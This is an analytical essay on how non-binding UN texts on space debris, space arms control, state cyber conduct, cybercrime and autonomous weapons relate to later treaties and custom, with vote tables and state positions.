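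The UN guidelines did not cause all of that improvement. Operators of large satellite constellations often choose low orbits because signals reach the ground sooner, and dead satellites fall out of those orbits within a few years. Operators also have a commercial reason to protect the orbits they use. The clearest effect of the UN text was to give regulators outside the original agencies an agreed standard to adopt, though the agencies' own guidelines might have served the same purpose. Better compliance has not solved the debris problem. The European Space Agency estimates that debris would keep increasing even without new launches, because break-ups and collisions of old objects create fragments faster than debris falls out of orbit.

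The guideline on deliberate destruction has had the least influence on conduct. In November 2021, fourteen years after joining the consensus on the guidelines, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test left more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. Many commercial operators follow the guidelines, partly because they need licences, which defence ministries do not usually have to seek before testing weapons.

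The debris rules could become custom through national legislation in the long run, but the evidence for this is still thin. Environmental impact assessment followed a similar path, according to Volynskaya (2023), in *Non-Legally Binding Political Commitments On Space Arms Control Norms*, a study for the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that works on space security and sustainability. The duty to assess harm across borders grew out of national laws, which 181 states had passed by 2011, rather than the UN declarations of 1972 and 1992 on the environment. Far fewer states license satellites, their time limits differ, and regulators seldom say that international law requires them.

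COPUOS still prefers guidelines. In 2019 it adopted 21 more on the long-term sustainability of space activities, and a working group studied how states apply them. At the committee's 2026 session, Switzerland welcomed the group's report and supported further common standards, citing the growing variety of space operators, according to the UN's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*.

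### Four decades of resolutions on an arms race

The 1967 treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not other weapons. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on preventing an arms race in space every year since 1981, almost always with very little opposition, but there is still no treaty on the subject.

The main text is undemanding. In the 2025 version, the Assembly called on states to contribute actively to preventing an arms race and to refrain from actions contrary to that aim. It also reaffirmed that the Conference on Disarmament has the main role in negotiating any agreement, and invited the Conference to set up a working group as early as possible. The Conference is a 65-member body in Geneva that decides by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. It had a committee on space from 1985 to 1994 but never gave that committee a mandate to negotiate.

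From 2020 to 2024, even the remaining dissenters let the main text pass without a vote. A UN committee report shows that China, India and Russia were among the sponsors in 2023. No leading state formally opposed a resolution that favoured negotiations in that period, but the negotiations still did not begin.

The consensus ended in 2025, when the United States and Israel asked for a vote and opposed the text. The First Committee adopted it by 174 to 2, with 1 abstention, and the plenary by 177 to 2, with Ukraine abstaining. The United States objected to the text's references to the 2008 Russian and Chinese draft treaty on weapons in space. The American delegate said that the draft neither defined a space weapon nor provided a way to check compliance, according to the UN's transcript of the debate, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). The sponsors had also disregarded the changes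 Washington proposed.

This was as much a return to an older position as a new one. Progreso Weekly's *U.S. & Israel lone votes against UN resolutions opposing arms race* describes a vote some years earlier in which 175 states supported a similar text and only the United States and Israel opposed it. Reaching Critical Will reported that the American delegation also forced votes in 2025 on texts unrelated to space, including one on disarmament and development. The space vote therefore partly reflects a general change in American policy towards the UN. The resolution had produced no negotiations while the United States accepted it, so the loss of consensus probably changed little in practice.

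The dispute behind the main text is over what a treaty should restrict. Russia and China want to ban the placing of weapons in space. Western governments would rather start with rules on conduct, such as not endangering other countries' satellites, and see whether others follow them. Each side sponsors its own resolutions, and the First Committee's votes on them in 2021 and 2025 show how positions moved. The 2021 figures come from a UN meeting summary and, for the resolution on responsible behaviours, from Payload's *UN Committee Votes "Yes" on Space Norms Resolution*.

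| Text | Main sponsors | 2021 (for–against–abstaining) | 2025 (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of an arms race in outer space | Egypt, Sri Lanka | Without a vote | 174–2–1 |
| Transparency and confidence-building measures | Russia, China | Without a vote | 169–3–2 |
| No first placement of weapons | Russia | 124–35–22 | 121–52–5 |
| Further practical measures | Russia | 126–9–46 | 119–49–7 |
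| Responsible behaviours | Britain | 163–8–9 | 165–7–2 |

The British text of 2021 created a working group, while its 2025 successor was a short decision that mainly kept the subject on the agenda. Support for the two contested Russian texts hardly changed over those four years, but many states that had abstained now voted against them. On "further practical measures", 41 states had voted against in the earlier session that Progreso Weekly described. That number fell to 9 in 2021 and rose to 49 in 2025. The 46 abstentions in 2021 were a better guide to later opposition than the negative votes.

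Both sides also failed in the Security Council, where a resolution could have been binding. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft on preventing an arms race in space. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained, UN Geneva (2024) reported. Russia's own draft then received seven votes for and seven against, with Switzerland abstaining, according to a UN account. The dispute extended to weapons of mass destruction, even though both powers had accepted a binding rule on them in 1967.

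The pattern continued in 2026. On 21 October Russia proposed that UN members take on national and international legal obligations not to place weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). Later that month the First Committee again adopted the texts on first placement and further practical measures. *外交部：愿推动外空探索成果惠及全人类* (曹, 2026), a Xinhua report, quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that they passed by a large majority, without giving figures. He said that China's foreign policy phrase about a shared future for humanity had appeared in the space resolutions for the tenth year running. Such wording may help China, but it gives China's rivals another reason to vote against the texts.

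### Missile tests and first placement compared

Two of the rival proposals are specific enough to compare directly. In resolution 77/41 of December 2022, the Assembly called on all states to commit not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to strike a satellite. The United States had made this commitment that April and sponsored the text. In 2014, Russia began a series of resolutions encouraging states to promise not to be the first to put weapons in space. The UN General Assembly's *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2025) records that the Assembly has adopted a version every year since.

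Violations of a ban on destructive missile tests are easier to detect than violations of a ban on weapons in orbit. A missile that destroys a satellite creates a cloud of fragments that several countries can track. A weapon in orbit may look like any other satellite, and a spacecraft that can approach another to repair it could also damage it. France, Britain and the United States made this objection in 2025, in a joint statement that also mentioned Russia's possible plans to put a nuclear weapon in space. The rule on missile tests therefore avoids much of the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe identified, but it covers only one way of attacking satellites.

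The promise not to be the first to place weapons in space is also conditional. Volynskaya notes that it would stop applying as soon as any other state placed one there. New Zealand voted against the 2025 text partly because it seemed to tacitly approve a second placement and did not cover weapons fired from the ground. Mexico voted in favour but stated that its support implied no right to respond in kind. Switzerland abstained and complained that the resolution's promoter had itself tested anti-satellite weapons.

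By September 2023, 35 states had declared that they would not carry out destructive missile tests. A unilateral declaration can bind the state that makes it, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about French statements on ending atmospheric nuclear tests. Volynskaya, a former legal adviser to the Russian space agency, applied the International Law Commission's conditions for binding declarations to the 35. Authorised officials had made them in clear language and without reservations, and no other state had directly opposed them. Only Germany had expressly called its declaration non-binding. Volynskaya concluded that some or even most of the others could create legal obligations.

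A government's statement can create a legal obligation, but this depends mainly on whether the government intended to be legally bound, and most governments did not say. The Commission's principles require a restrictive reading where the scope of such an obligation is in doubt. Volynskaya also presumes good faith unless there is evidence against it. A government may announce a policy clearly and still believe its successor can change it.

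The other weakness is that only one of the four states that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, the United States, had joined the pledge. It also voted for resolution 77/41, while Russia and China were among the nine states that voted against it and India was among the nine that abstained. For most of the other 34 states that joined the pledge, not testing such a missile is no change in conduct, and under the Commission's approach to custom it is weak evidence of practice. The United States' pledge still carries some weight because it gave up a kind of test it had carried out in 2008, although it had other means of attacking satellites and may not have been planning more tests.

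Volynskaya argues that the two proposals complement each other. In her scheme, states would first make broad promises about placement, then firmer ones about missile tests, and the Assembly would record their progress in resolutions that it might eventually merge. The scheme is legally coherent, but the sponsors of one proposal are the main opponents of the other, and opposition to "no first placement" has grown since she wrote.

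In 2025, Pakistan's delegate accepted that non-binding measures had helped to prepare binding ones, but objected that the British approach dealt only with behaviour and ignored the weapons that states were building. Cuba went further, arguing that voluntary norms made a treaty less of a priority. This is the sceptical account of soft law, but Cuba's objection doesn't show that a treaty would be closer without the voluntary norms. It is too early to judge resolution 77/41 by the ten-year standard, which runs to the end of 2032. None of the four states has carried out a destructive missile test since the vote, but years often passed between tests before the vote too.

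### What changed after the 1970s

One common explanation for the end of treaty-making is that COPUOS became too large. Its membership did grow steadily, as the table shows.

| Text | Year the Assembly adopted or approved it | COPUOS members | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1966 | 28 | Treaty |
| Rescue Agreement | 1967 | 28 | Treaty |
| Liability Convention | 1971 | 28 | Treaty |
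| Registration Convention | 1974 | 37 | Treaty |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | 47 | Treaty, few parties |
| Broadcasting principles | 1982 | 53 | Resolution, contested |
| Remote sensing principles | 1986 | 53 | Resolution |
| Nuclear power principles | 1992 | 53 | Resolution |
| Benefits declaration | 1996 | 61 | Resolution |

As the committee grew, its members could still reach consensus on wording as long as it did not bind them. Forty-seven members agreed on a treaty in 1979, and much larger numbers agreed on the non-binding debris and sustainability guidelines. The committee now has more than a hundred members, each of which can block a text under consensus, but size alone doesn't explain the change from treaties to resolutions.

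The number of states and companies with interests to protect in space also grew, so a bargain between the Soviet Union and the United States could no longer settle the rules for everyone. When negotiators wrote the 1967 treaty, those two countries carried out almost all launches. France had launched its first satellite only in 1965. Japan and China followed in 1970, India in 1980 and Israel in 1988, each on its own rocket. Private companies moved from communications into Earth imaging and later into launching.

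Diverging interests seem to have mattered more than numbers. In the 1960s both superpowers wanted to exclude territorial claims on the Moon and could accept the other principles without giving up existing programmes. Later proposals would have required states with space technology to give those without it control over broadcasts and images, a share of lunar resources, or the technology itself. Developing countries had good reasons to ask for these things, but the states with the technology had little reason to make them legally binding. On weapons, the leading states disagreed with each other. In its 2006 national space policy, the United States opposed new legal regimes that would limit its access to or use of space.

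A less pessimistic explanation is that governments needed fewer new treaties because the early ones already covered liability, registration, jurisdiction and the authorisation of private operators. Technical rules on debris also change too quickly for a text that dozens of parliaments must ratify. Existing law can sometimes make a new treaty unnecessary. In a statement to a UN working group on the space arms race in July 2026, the Secure World Foundation suggested that some sharing of information might already follow from the duties in the 1967 treaty to supervise private operators and report on space activities. This explanation works well for debris but not for conventional weapons in orbit, where the Assembly has asked for a further agreement for more than forty years.

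Even routine decisions have become harder to reach. In July 2026 the Secure World Foundation described COPUOS as strained by its growing membership, the UN's shortage of cash and tension among the major space powers. The committee left its 2027 agenda and schedule to further consultations under its Italian chair, aiming to agree on them in October.

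## Cyber norms: agreed by all, still voluntary

In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by eleven norms for the use of computer networks. It did so without a vote, and governments have reaffirmed the norms by consensus several times since, but the norms are still voluntary. In December 2019 the Assembly passed a resolution on cybercrime by only 79 votes to 60, and five years later it adopted a treaty on that subject. The two processes are useful to compare because they overlapped in time and involved many of the same governments, although they dealt with different kinds of conduct.

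### From a Russian proposal to eleven norms

Russia brought the subject to the Assembly in 1998 and in its first draft raised the idea of an international ban on particularly dangerous "information weapons". In Resolution 53/70, adopted without a vote that December, the Assembly only asked governments whether international principles would be advisable. The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018) cites the yearly resolutions that followed. The United States cast the only vote against them from 2005 to 2008, then rejoined the consensus in 2009.

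Groups of government experts did most of the drafting. Each group had members from 15 to 25 countries and could report only by consensus. The first group failed to reach agreement in 2005, and the second recommended further talks on norms in 2010. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the eleven norms, and the Assembly endorsed their report in resolution 70/237.

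The Assembly wanted states to be "guided" by the text, as it had with the space declaration of 1963. But the experts of 2015 called their norms voluntary and non-binding rather than "legal principles", and added that the norms did not restrict anything international law allows. This wording made it very hard to argue later that the Assembly had expressed *opinio juris*, and probably made the norms easier for the leading states to accept.

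### What the norms cover

The list below follows the order and lettering of the 2015 report.

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make information technology more stable and secure |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| (c) | Not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
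| (d) | Cooperate against criminal and terrorist use of the technology |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression |
| (f) | Not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| (i) | Protect supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools |
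| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities |
| (k) | Not attack other states' computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks |

Most of the list is about cooperation or self-protection. The clearest limits on what governments may do to each other are in (c), (f) and (k).

Norm (f) is the best known, and its full wording is narrower than the summary in the table. It covers only activity that violates a state's obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or disrupts its services to the public. The attack on Ukraine's electricity grid on 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly adopted resolution 70/237, deliberately damaged critical infrastructure and disrupted its service to the public. Intruders took control of systems at three distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about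 225,000 customers for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denies carrying it out.

But even if everyone accepted that Russia was responsible, lawyers would still have to show which legal obligation it violated. Governments disagree about whether a temporary power cut is a use of force, an unlawful intervention or a violation of sovereignty, so a government can support norm (f) without accepting that any particular attack would breach it.

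The norm also does not cover preparing for an attack. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers had positioned themselves inside the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, probably to disrupt services in a crisis. China denied it. This kind of activity worries governments most, but if the hackers damaged nothing, they arguably did not breach norm (f).

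It is unclear whether norm (c) covers criminals who work from another country. In May 2021 a ransomware gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut its pipeline for several days. President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but he believed the criminals were in Russia and that its government had some responsibility to deal with them. Norm (c), read strictly, may not apply, because only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act. The duty to cooperate against crime in norm (d) fits better but is vaguer.

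In January 2022 Russia arrested alleged members of another gang, REvil, and said it had acted on information from the United States. The norms call for such conduct, but Biden had pressed President Vladimir Putin on ransomware directly, so the bilateral talks explain the arrests better than the UN text. The cooperation broke down within weeks, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

Norm (c) resembles an older binding rule. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Several European governments think this duty already applies to computer networks, but the United States has not accepted this. If those governments are right, the binding rule comes from custom much older than the Assembly's list.

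### Rival resolutions in 2018

The next expert group failed in June 2017 because its members could not agree on whether to mention self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. The American expert thought a report without them would be pointless, while the Cuban expert objected that including them would help turn cyberspace into a theatre of war.

In 2018 the United States submitted a resolution proposing another small expert group. Russia submitted one proposing a working group open to all UN members, which would develop the norms further and act by consensus. Russia's resolution also contained its own version of the norms, and Western governments complained that it had altered what the experts agreed in 2015.

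The table gives the votes on these two texts and on the following year's cybercrime resolution. The committee counts for 2018 come from UN meeting coverage, and the plenary counts come from UNODA's *First Committee Resolutions and Decisions Database* and the UN General Assembly's *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security* (2018).

| Resolution | Sponsor | Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for–against–abstaining) | What it set up |
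|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73/27 (2018) | Russia | 109–45–16 | 119–46–14 | Working group open to all members |
| 73/266 (2018) | United States | 139–11–18 | 138–12–16 | Group of government experts |
| 74/247 (2019) | Russia | 88–58–34 | 79–60–33 | Committee to draft a cybercrime treaty |

Neither of the 2018 texts was near-unanimous. But at least 64 of the Assembly's 193 members must have voted for both, so many governments probably cared more about having talks than about choosing a side.

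The two groups worked in parallel, and both reported by consensus in 2021. The open working group's report mattered because every UN member could take part in negotiating it. The experts' report was more detailed. On norm (c), for example, they explained that a state does not have to monitor everything on its networks, but should take reasonable and feasible steps once it learns of a wrongful act. In December 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The consensus survived the rival forums, but the two reports mostly confirmed and explained what states had accepted in 2015.

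### A permanent forum

By then a second working group had begun a five-year term. France and many other countries wanted it to be followed by a permanent programme to help governments apply the existing norms, while Russia wanted a body that could also develop binding rules. On 11 July 2025 the group adopted a final report by consensus and agreed to create what Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls the UN's first "permanent mechanism" on the subject. The Assembly endorsed the report that December in resolution 80/16, again without a vote.

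The new body is called the Global Mechanism. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, it will discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with less capacity. It holds a plenary every year and a review conference every five years. It has no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Procedure took up much of the Global Mechanism's first year. In March 2026 the members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records that Russia did not oppose López but objected to the written procedure states had used to approve the candidacy beforehand. The first plenary followed in July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute,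 describes disputes over who should appoint the leaders of two thematic groups and objections that kept some non-governmental organisations out. On substance, delegates spent much of their time on ransomware, attacks on infrastructure such as undersea cables, and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and write convincing phishing messages.

The Mechanism decides by consensus. López told delegates that consensus "cannot in practice become an endless negotiation over every word", according to an unofficial transcript of the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Global Partners Digital (2026), an organisation that works on human rights and technology, warned that interpreting consensus strictly as unanimity could slow progress and reduce ambition. The thematic groups are due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA.

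### The arguments over a binding treaty

Russia is the main supporter of a treaty on what states may do in cyberspace, and in 2023 it and several allies submitted an outline for one. At the July plenary its delegation again stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). NAIIS, a Russian association that takes part in the talks, told an online meeting that month that the Mechanism's most important function was to help states move towards "additional binding legal obligations". It argued that these would make the use of information technology more peaceful and could help secure supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software and hardware.

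China, Cuba and Iran have similarly argued that governments can ignore voluntary norms whenever they like, and that existing law, written for physical force, leaves gaps that powerful countries can exploit. They also distrust the Western practice of accusing other governments of cyberattacks without publishing all the evidence, and want common rules on what an accuser must show.

The United States and most European governments reply that binding law already exists, because the UN Charter and the rest of international law apply online. They see the problem as some states disregarding the rules, which a new treaty would not change. They also argue that negotiating one would take years and draw attention away from putting the agreed norms into practice. Western governments also suspect that Russia's idea of "information security" covers political content, so a treaty could be used to justify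 censorship.

Verification is a serious problem for the treaty's supporters because cyber weapons fall into the worst of Vaynman and Volpe's categories. An inspector who could confirm that an intelligence agency had no attack tools would also learn most of its secrets. States could still sign a treaty they cannot verify, as they did on biological weapons, but they are less likely to agree to a demanding one.

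Disagreement over how existing law applies weakens the Western argument. Norm (f) refers back to international law, so it is only as clear as that law is. Each side's position also suits its interests. The United States and its allies have large offensive programmes, which voluntary norms leave mostly unrestricted. Russia calls for binding rules while other governments blame it for some of the most damaging attacks on record. Its supporters have not explained how a treaty would restrain a state that denies its operations.

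### Do governments observe the norms?

Evidence of how states behave comes mainly from lists of incidents, government accusations and what states report about their own policies. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a research project, collect public reports of state-backed operations. Such operations clearly continued after 2015, including some against critical infrastructure. But most of the reports come from Western governments and security companies, which seldom expose Western operations. Detection has also improved, which may explain part of any rise in the count.

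Turning such a list into a measure of compliance is harder still. To establish a breach of norm (f), a researcher would need to know who ordered an attack, whether they meant to cause damage, and which legal obligation they violated. Public reports seldom establish all three. It is also difficult to show that the norms have restrained anyone, because nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and decided against, and a government that did hold back may have feared retaliation.

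The norms have not prevented serious attacks. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused damage that American officials put at about ten billion dollars. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite operator Viasat disabled modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, cutting the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments attributed both attacks to Russia, which had joined the consensus on the norms in 2015. Russia denied responsibility.

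These attacks took place during an armed conflict, when states are least likely to show restraint. Iran's attack on Albania in July 2022 is a better test because the two countries were not at war. The attack destroyed data and took government services offline, and Albania broke off diplomatic relations that September. Iran denied involvement.

Accusations are better evidence that governments use the norms. The United States said that Iran's conduct towards Albania disregarded the norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. In July 2021, after hackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's email servers, the European Union urged China to stop malicious activity from its territory and to take "reasonably available and feasible steps" against it. That phrase comes from the UN experts' explanation of norm (c), finished less than two months earlier.

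At the Global Mechanism's July plenary, Ukraine defended public attribution as a form of joint protest against malicious behaviour. In the same exchange, Russia accused other delegations of politicising the talks with baseless claims, according to the UN transcript. So far, mostly Western states and their partners have cited the norms in accusations, and mostly against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The norms are therefore still some way from being a standard that every state applies.

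Governments that accuse another state of a cyberattack usually call it irresponsible or contrary to agreed norms, and seldom call it illegal. In 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a "flagrant violation of international law", but did not name the rule. As long as governments avoid naming legal rules, their accusations are evidence of uptake, but only weak evidence of the *opinio juris* needed for custom.

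Many governments have also adopted policies that match the norms. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations endorsed all eleven in principle in 2018, and Britain and Australia published accounts of how they apply each one. UNIDIR runs a survey of how governments implement the norms. The survey can show which laws and agencies exist, but it relies on self-reporting, and the governments that respond are probably the more active ones.

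Norm (j), on vulnerabilities, shows how much adoption can differ. Since 2022, European Union law has required each member state to name a team that helps researchers and manufacturers deal with newly found flaws. China has required manufacturers since 2021 to report such flaws to a government ministry within two days, and some security researchers fear that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reports to prepare attacks. Both the EU and China could say their rules apply the norm, but they could have adopted those rules without it, since several countries and technical standards bodies had disclosure rules before 2015.

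In 2024, the working group opened a directory of officials whom states can contact during an incident. It is the clearest practical product of the UN process. Zimbabwe's delegate called it one of the group's most practical achievements, and Russia wants to develop it further. The directory helps governments communicate without requiring any of them to give up a capability.

### The Cybercrime Convention

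The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian alternative to the Budapest Convention, a treaty the Council of Europe adopted in 2001 to help police in different countries investigate online crime. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that 82 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, including the United States. Russia helped prepare that treaty but never signed it, because it thought one article infringed its sovereignty. Russia presented its own draft at a security forum in 2016 and submitted a version to the UN the next year.

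In December 2019 the Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on the criminal use of information and communications technologies. The European Union and the United States objected, according to Gulf Today's *UN gives green light to draft treat to combat cybercrime* (2019). They already had a treaty that worked for them and saw the Russian plan as a threat to it. Only about two fifths of members voted for the resolution that started the negotiations, and 21 did not vote, the voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) shows.

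The next dispute was over how the committee would make decisions. In 2021 the Assembly told it to seek consensus but allowed it to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if that failed. According to UN coverage, one delegate pointed out before the vote that under the Assembly's rules of procedure "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus".

Western governments took part despite having opposed the project, and they changed it considerably. Russia had wanted it to cover a long list of offences, including extremism and subversion. The final text mainly covers hacking, fraud and the sexual abuse of children, along with the sharing of electronic evidence on other serious crimes. In the last session, in August 2024, Iran and some other states tried to remove human rights safeguards, but the committee voted down their proposals and then approved the text by consensus.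 The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, and UN (2024) described it as the first international anti-crime treaty in 20 years.

The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and gained 72 signatories there, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's treaty record, lists Russia, China, Britain, France and the European Union among them. Germany and Canada signed in mid-2026. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that the convention had 96 signatories but only three ratifications by 4 December 2026. The United States has not signed.

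The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and received only three in thirteen months, so it does not yet bind anyone. That is slow, but parliaments often take years to approve such texts. The UN's convention on organised crime, which also needed 40, entered into force almost three years after it opened for signature in 2000.

Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified the convention, and all three opted out of the clause that would let other parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and Qatari law. Russia plans to submit the convention to its parliament by the end of 2026, also with reservations, according to Meduza.

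Governments are already arguing about how to extend the treaty. In January 2026, the committee failed to agree on rules of procedure for future meetings of the parties, mainly because of a dispute over non-governmental organisations. Russia and China have nevertheless proposed a supplementary protocol (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Russia's draft would bring back extremism as an offence and widen electronic surveillance powers. China's proposal would make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the European Union first want proof that existing law leaves a gap. States will discuss the proposals in January 2027.

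### Why the contested resolution led to a treaty

The 2019 resolution carried a negotiating mandate, and none of the resolutions on the norms did. This explains why a committee began drafting a treaty, but not why it succeeded. The committee's voting rule helped, because Iran could only force votes that it lost, whereas strict consensus would have given it something close to a veto. Western governments could not block the project either, so they had a strong reason to stay and improve the text.

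The subject was probably more important. The Cybercrime Convention is aimed mainly at private criminals, whom no government represents at the UN. It gives police and prosecutors powers and foreign help, and it requires intelligence agencies and armed forces to give up very little. A binding version of norm (f) would restrict both directly. The United States, Russia and China all want to keep their offensive capabilities, and each doubts that the others would comply.

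Russia's choices fit this explanation. In 2018 its resolution on state conduct won 119 votes, 40 more than its cybercrime resolution won a year later. Russia could perhaps have asked that majority for a treaty, but it asked for a working group that acted by consensus. A treaty on state attacks would have been worth little without the United States and its allies, whereas a treaty on sharing evidence is useful to any two countries that join it, even if others stay out.

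The negotiators also had models in the Budapest Convention and earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption, whereas nothing comparable existed for state conduct. Much of the new convention resembles those treaties, which meant that many Western governments were already following similar rules. Once the broader offences proposed by Russia had been dropped, letting the convention pass meant giving up much less than its former opponents had feared in 2019.

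Unlike the space declaration, Resolution 74/247 contained no list of rules for a treaty to take over, only an instruction to write some, so the convention is not the same kind of hardening. The nearest of the eleven norms is (d), on cooperation against crime, and the convention will make much of its substance binding if it enters into force. But the treaty came from a separate committee and has a separate history. Russia circulated its first draft convention in 2016, only months after the Assembly endorsed the norms, as a replacement for a treaty from 2001.

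## Autonomous weapons: large majorities and no negotiating mandate

The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023, asking for more in each resolution than in the last. The parties to the CCW have discussed the same weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a rule that lets any party block a decision. In November 2026 they agreed to two more years of work but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

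The votes are public, but diplomats settled the final wording privately in Geneva. The most detailed account comes from Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the advocacy group Lex International. The group's founder criticised the outcome as a delay, according to an Associated Press report of 21 November 2026. Løvold's record of the successive drafts is specific and fits other reports, but his assessment of the result is that of a disappointed supporter.

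### Four votes, each on a stronger request

The vote for 2026 is that of the First Committee, and the others are those of the plenary.

| Text | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Main request | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | For |
| 79/62 (2024) | 166–3–15 | Informal talks in New York, open to all states | For |
| 80/57 (2025) | 164–6–7 | That CCW parties complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations | Against |
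| A/C.1/81/L.37 (2026) | 163–5–9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Against |

The New York talks mattered because about a third of UN members are not parties to the CCW and have no vote in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, noted that the talks were the first to include all states.

The last two texts moved from discussion towards negotiation, but they left open what states would negotiate, because an "instrument" can be either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. A government could therefore vote for the 2026 text without wanting binding rules.

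Russia voted against all four resolutions. According to the United Nations record of the 2023 committee meeting, it also opposed four paragraphs of a text that mainly asked for a report. China abstained in each of the first three years. India voted against the first resolution and abstained on the second. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Israel abstained on both of those and joined the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea in opposing the 2026 text.

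The most important change came from the United States, which supported the resolution in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. By then the text mentioned future negotiations, but the main reason for the switch was probably that President Donald Trump had taken office. The United States also turned against a resolution on military AI that autumn, although the main new step in that text was a three-day exchange of views, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

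The United States already opposed a treaty before that change. In December 2021, under President Joe Biden, its delegation in Geneva rejected a binding instrument and proposed a voluntary code of conduct. In 2023 and 2024, the United States voted for a report and some consultations, which did not conflict with that position or amount to support for a treaty.

Human Rights Watch lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the fifteen states that abstained in 2024, and notes that many of the states that withheld support were investing heavily in military AI. These six countries are at war with Russia or fear a Russian attack, so they had reason to be wary of limits that Russia might reject. Abstentions fell to seven in 2025, even though that year's resolution was more demanding.

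### The talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

The parties to the CCW decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met on the subject in May 2014. After three years of informal talks, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party may attend. It has met since 2017 and decides by consensus.

Its best-known early result is a set of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States should also check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. The final principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject.

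Russia, China and the United States all joined the consensus on the principles, which mostly restated duties that states already had. Some national policies match the principles, but this is weak evidence of uptake because a matching policy may be older than the principles. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, dates from 2012, before the principles were adopted.

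At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, refused. The parties instead told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In November 2023 they went further and asked the experts for a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", in time for the next Review Conference in 2026.

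The 2023 decision came about two weeks after the First Committee's first vote on autonomous weapons. The vote may have pressured the CCW parties to show progress, since the Assembly could otherwise take over the subject. But the experts' mandate was due for renewal anyway, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the vote influenced the decision.

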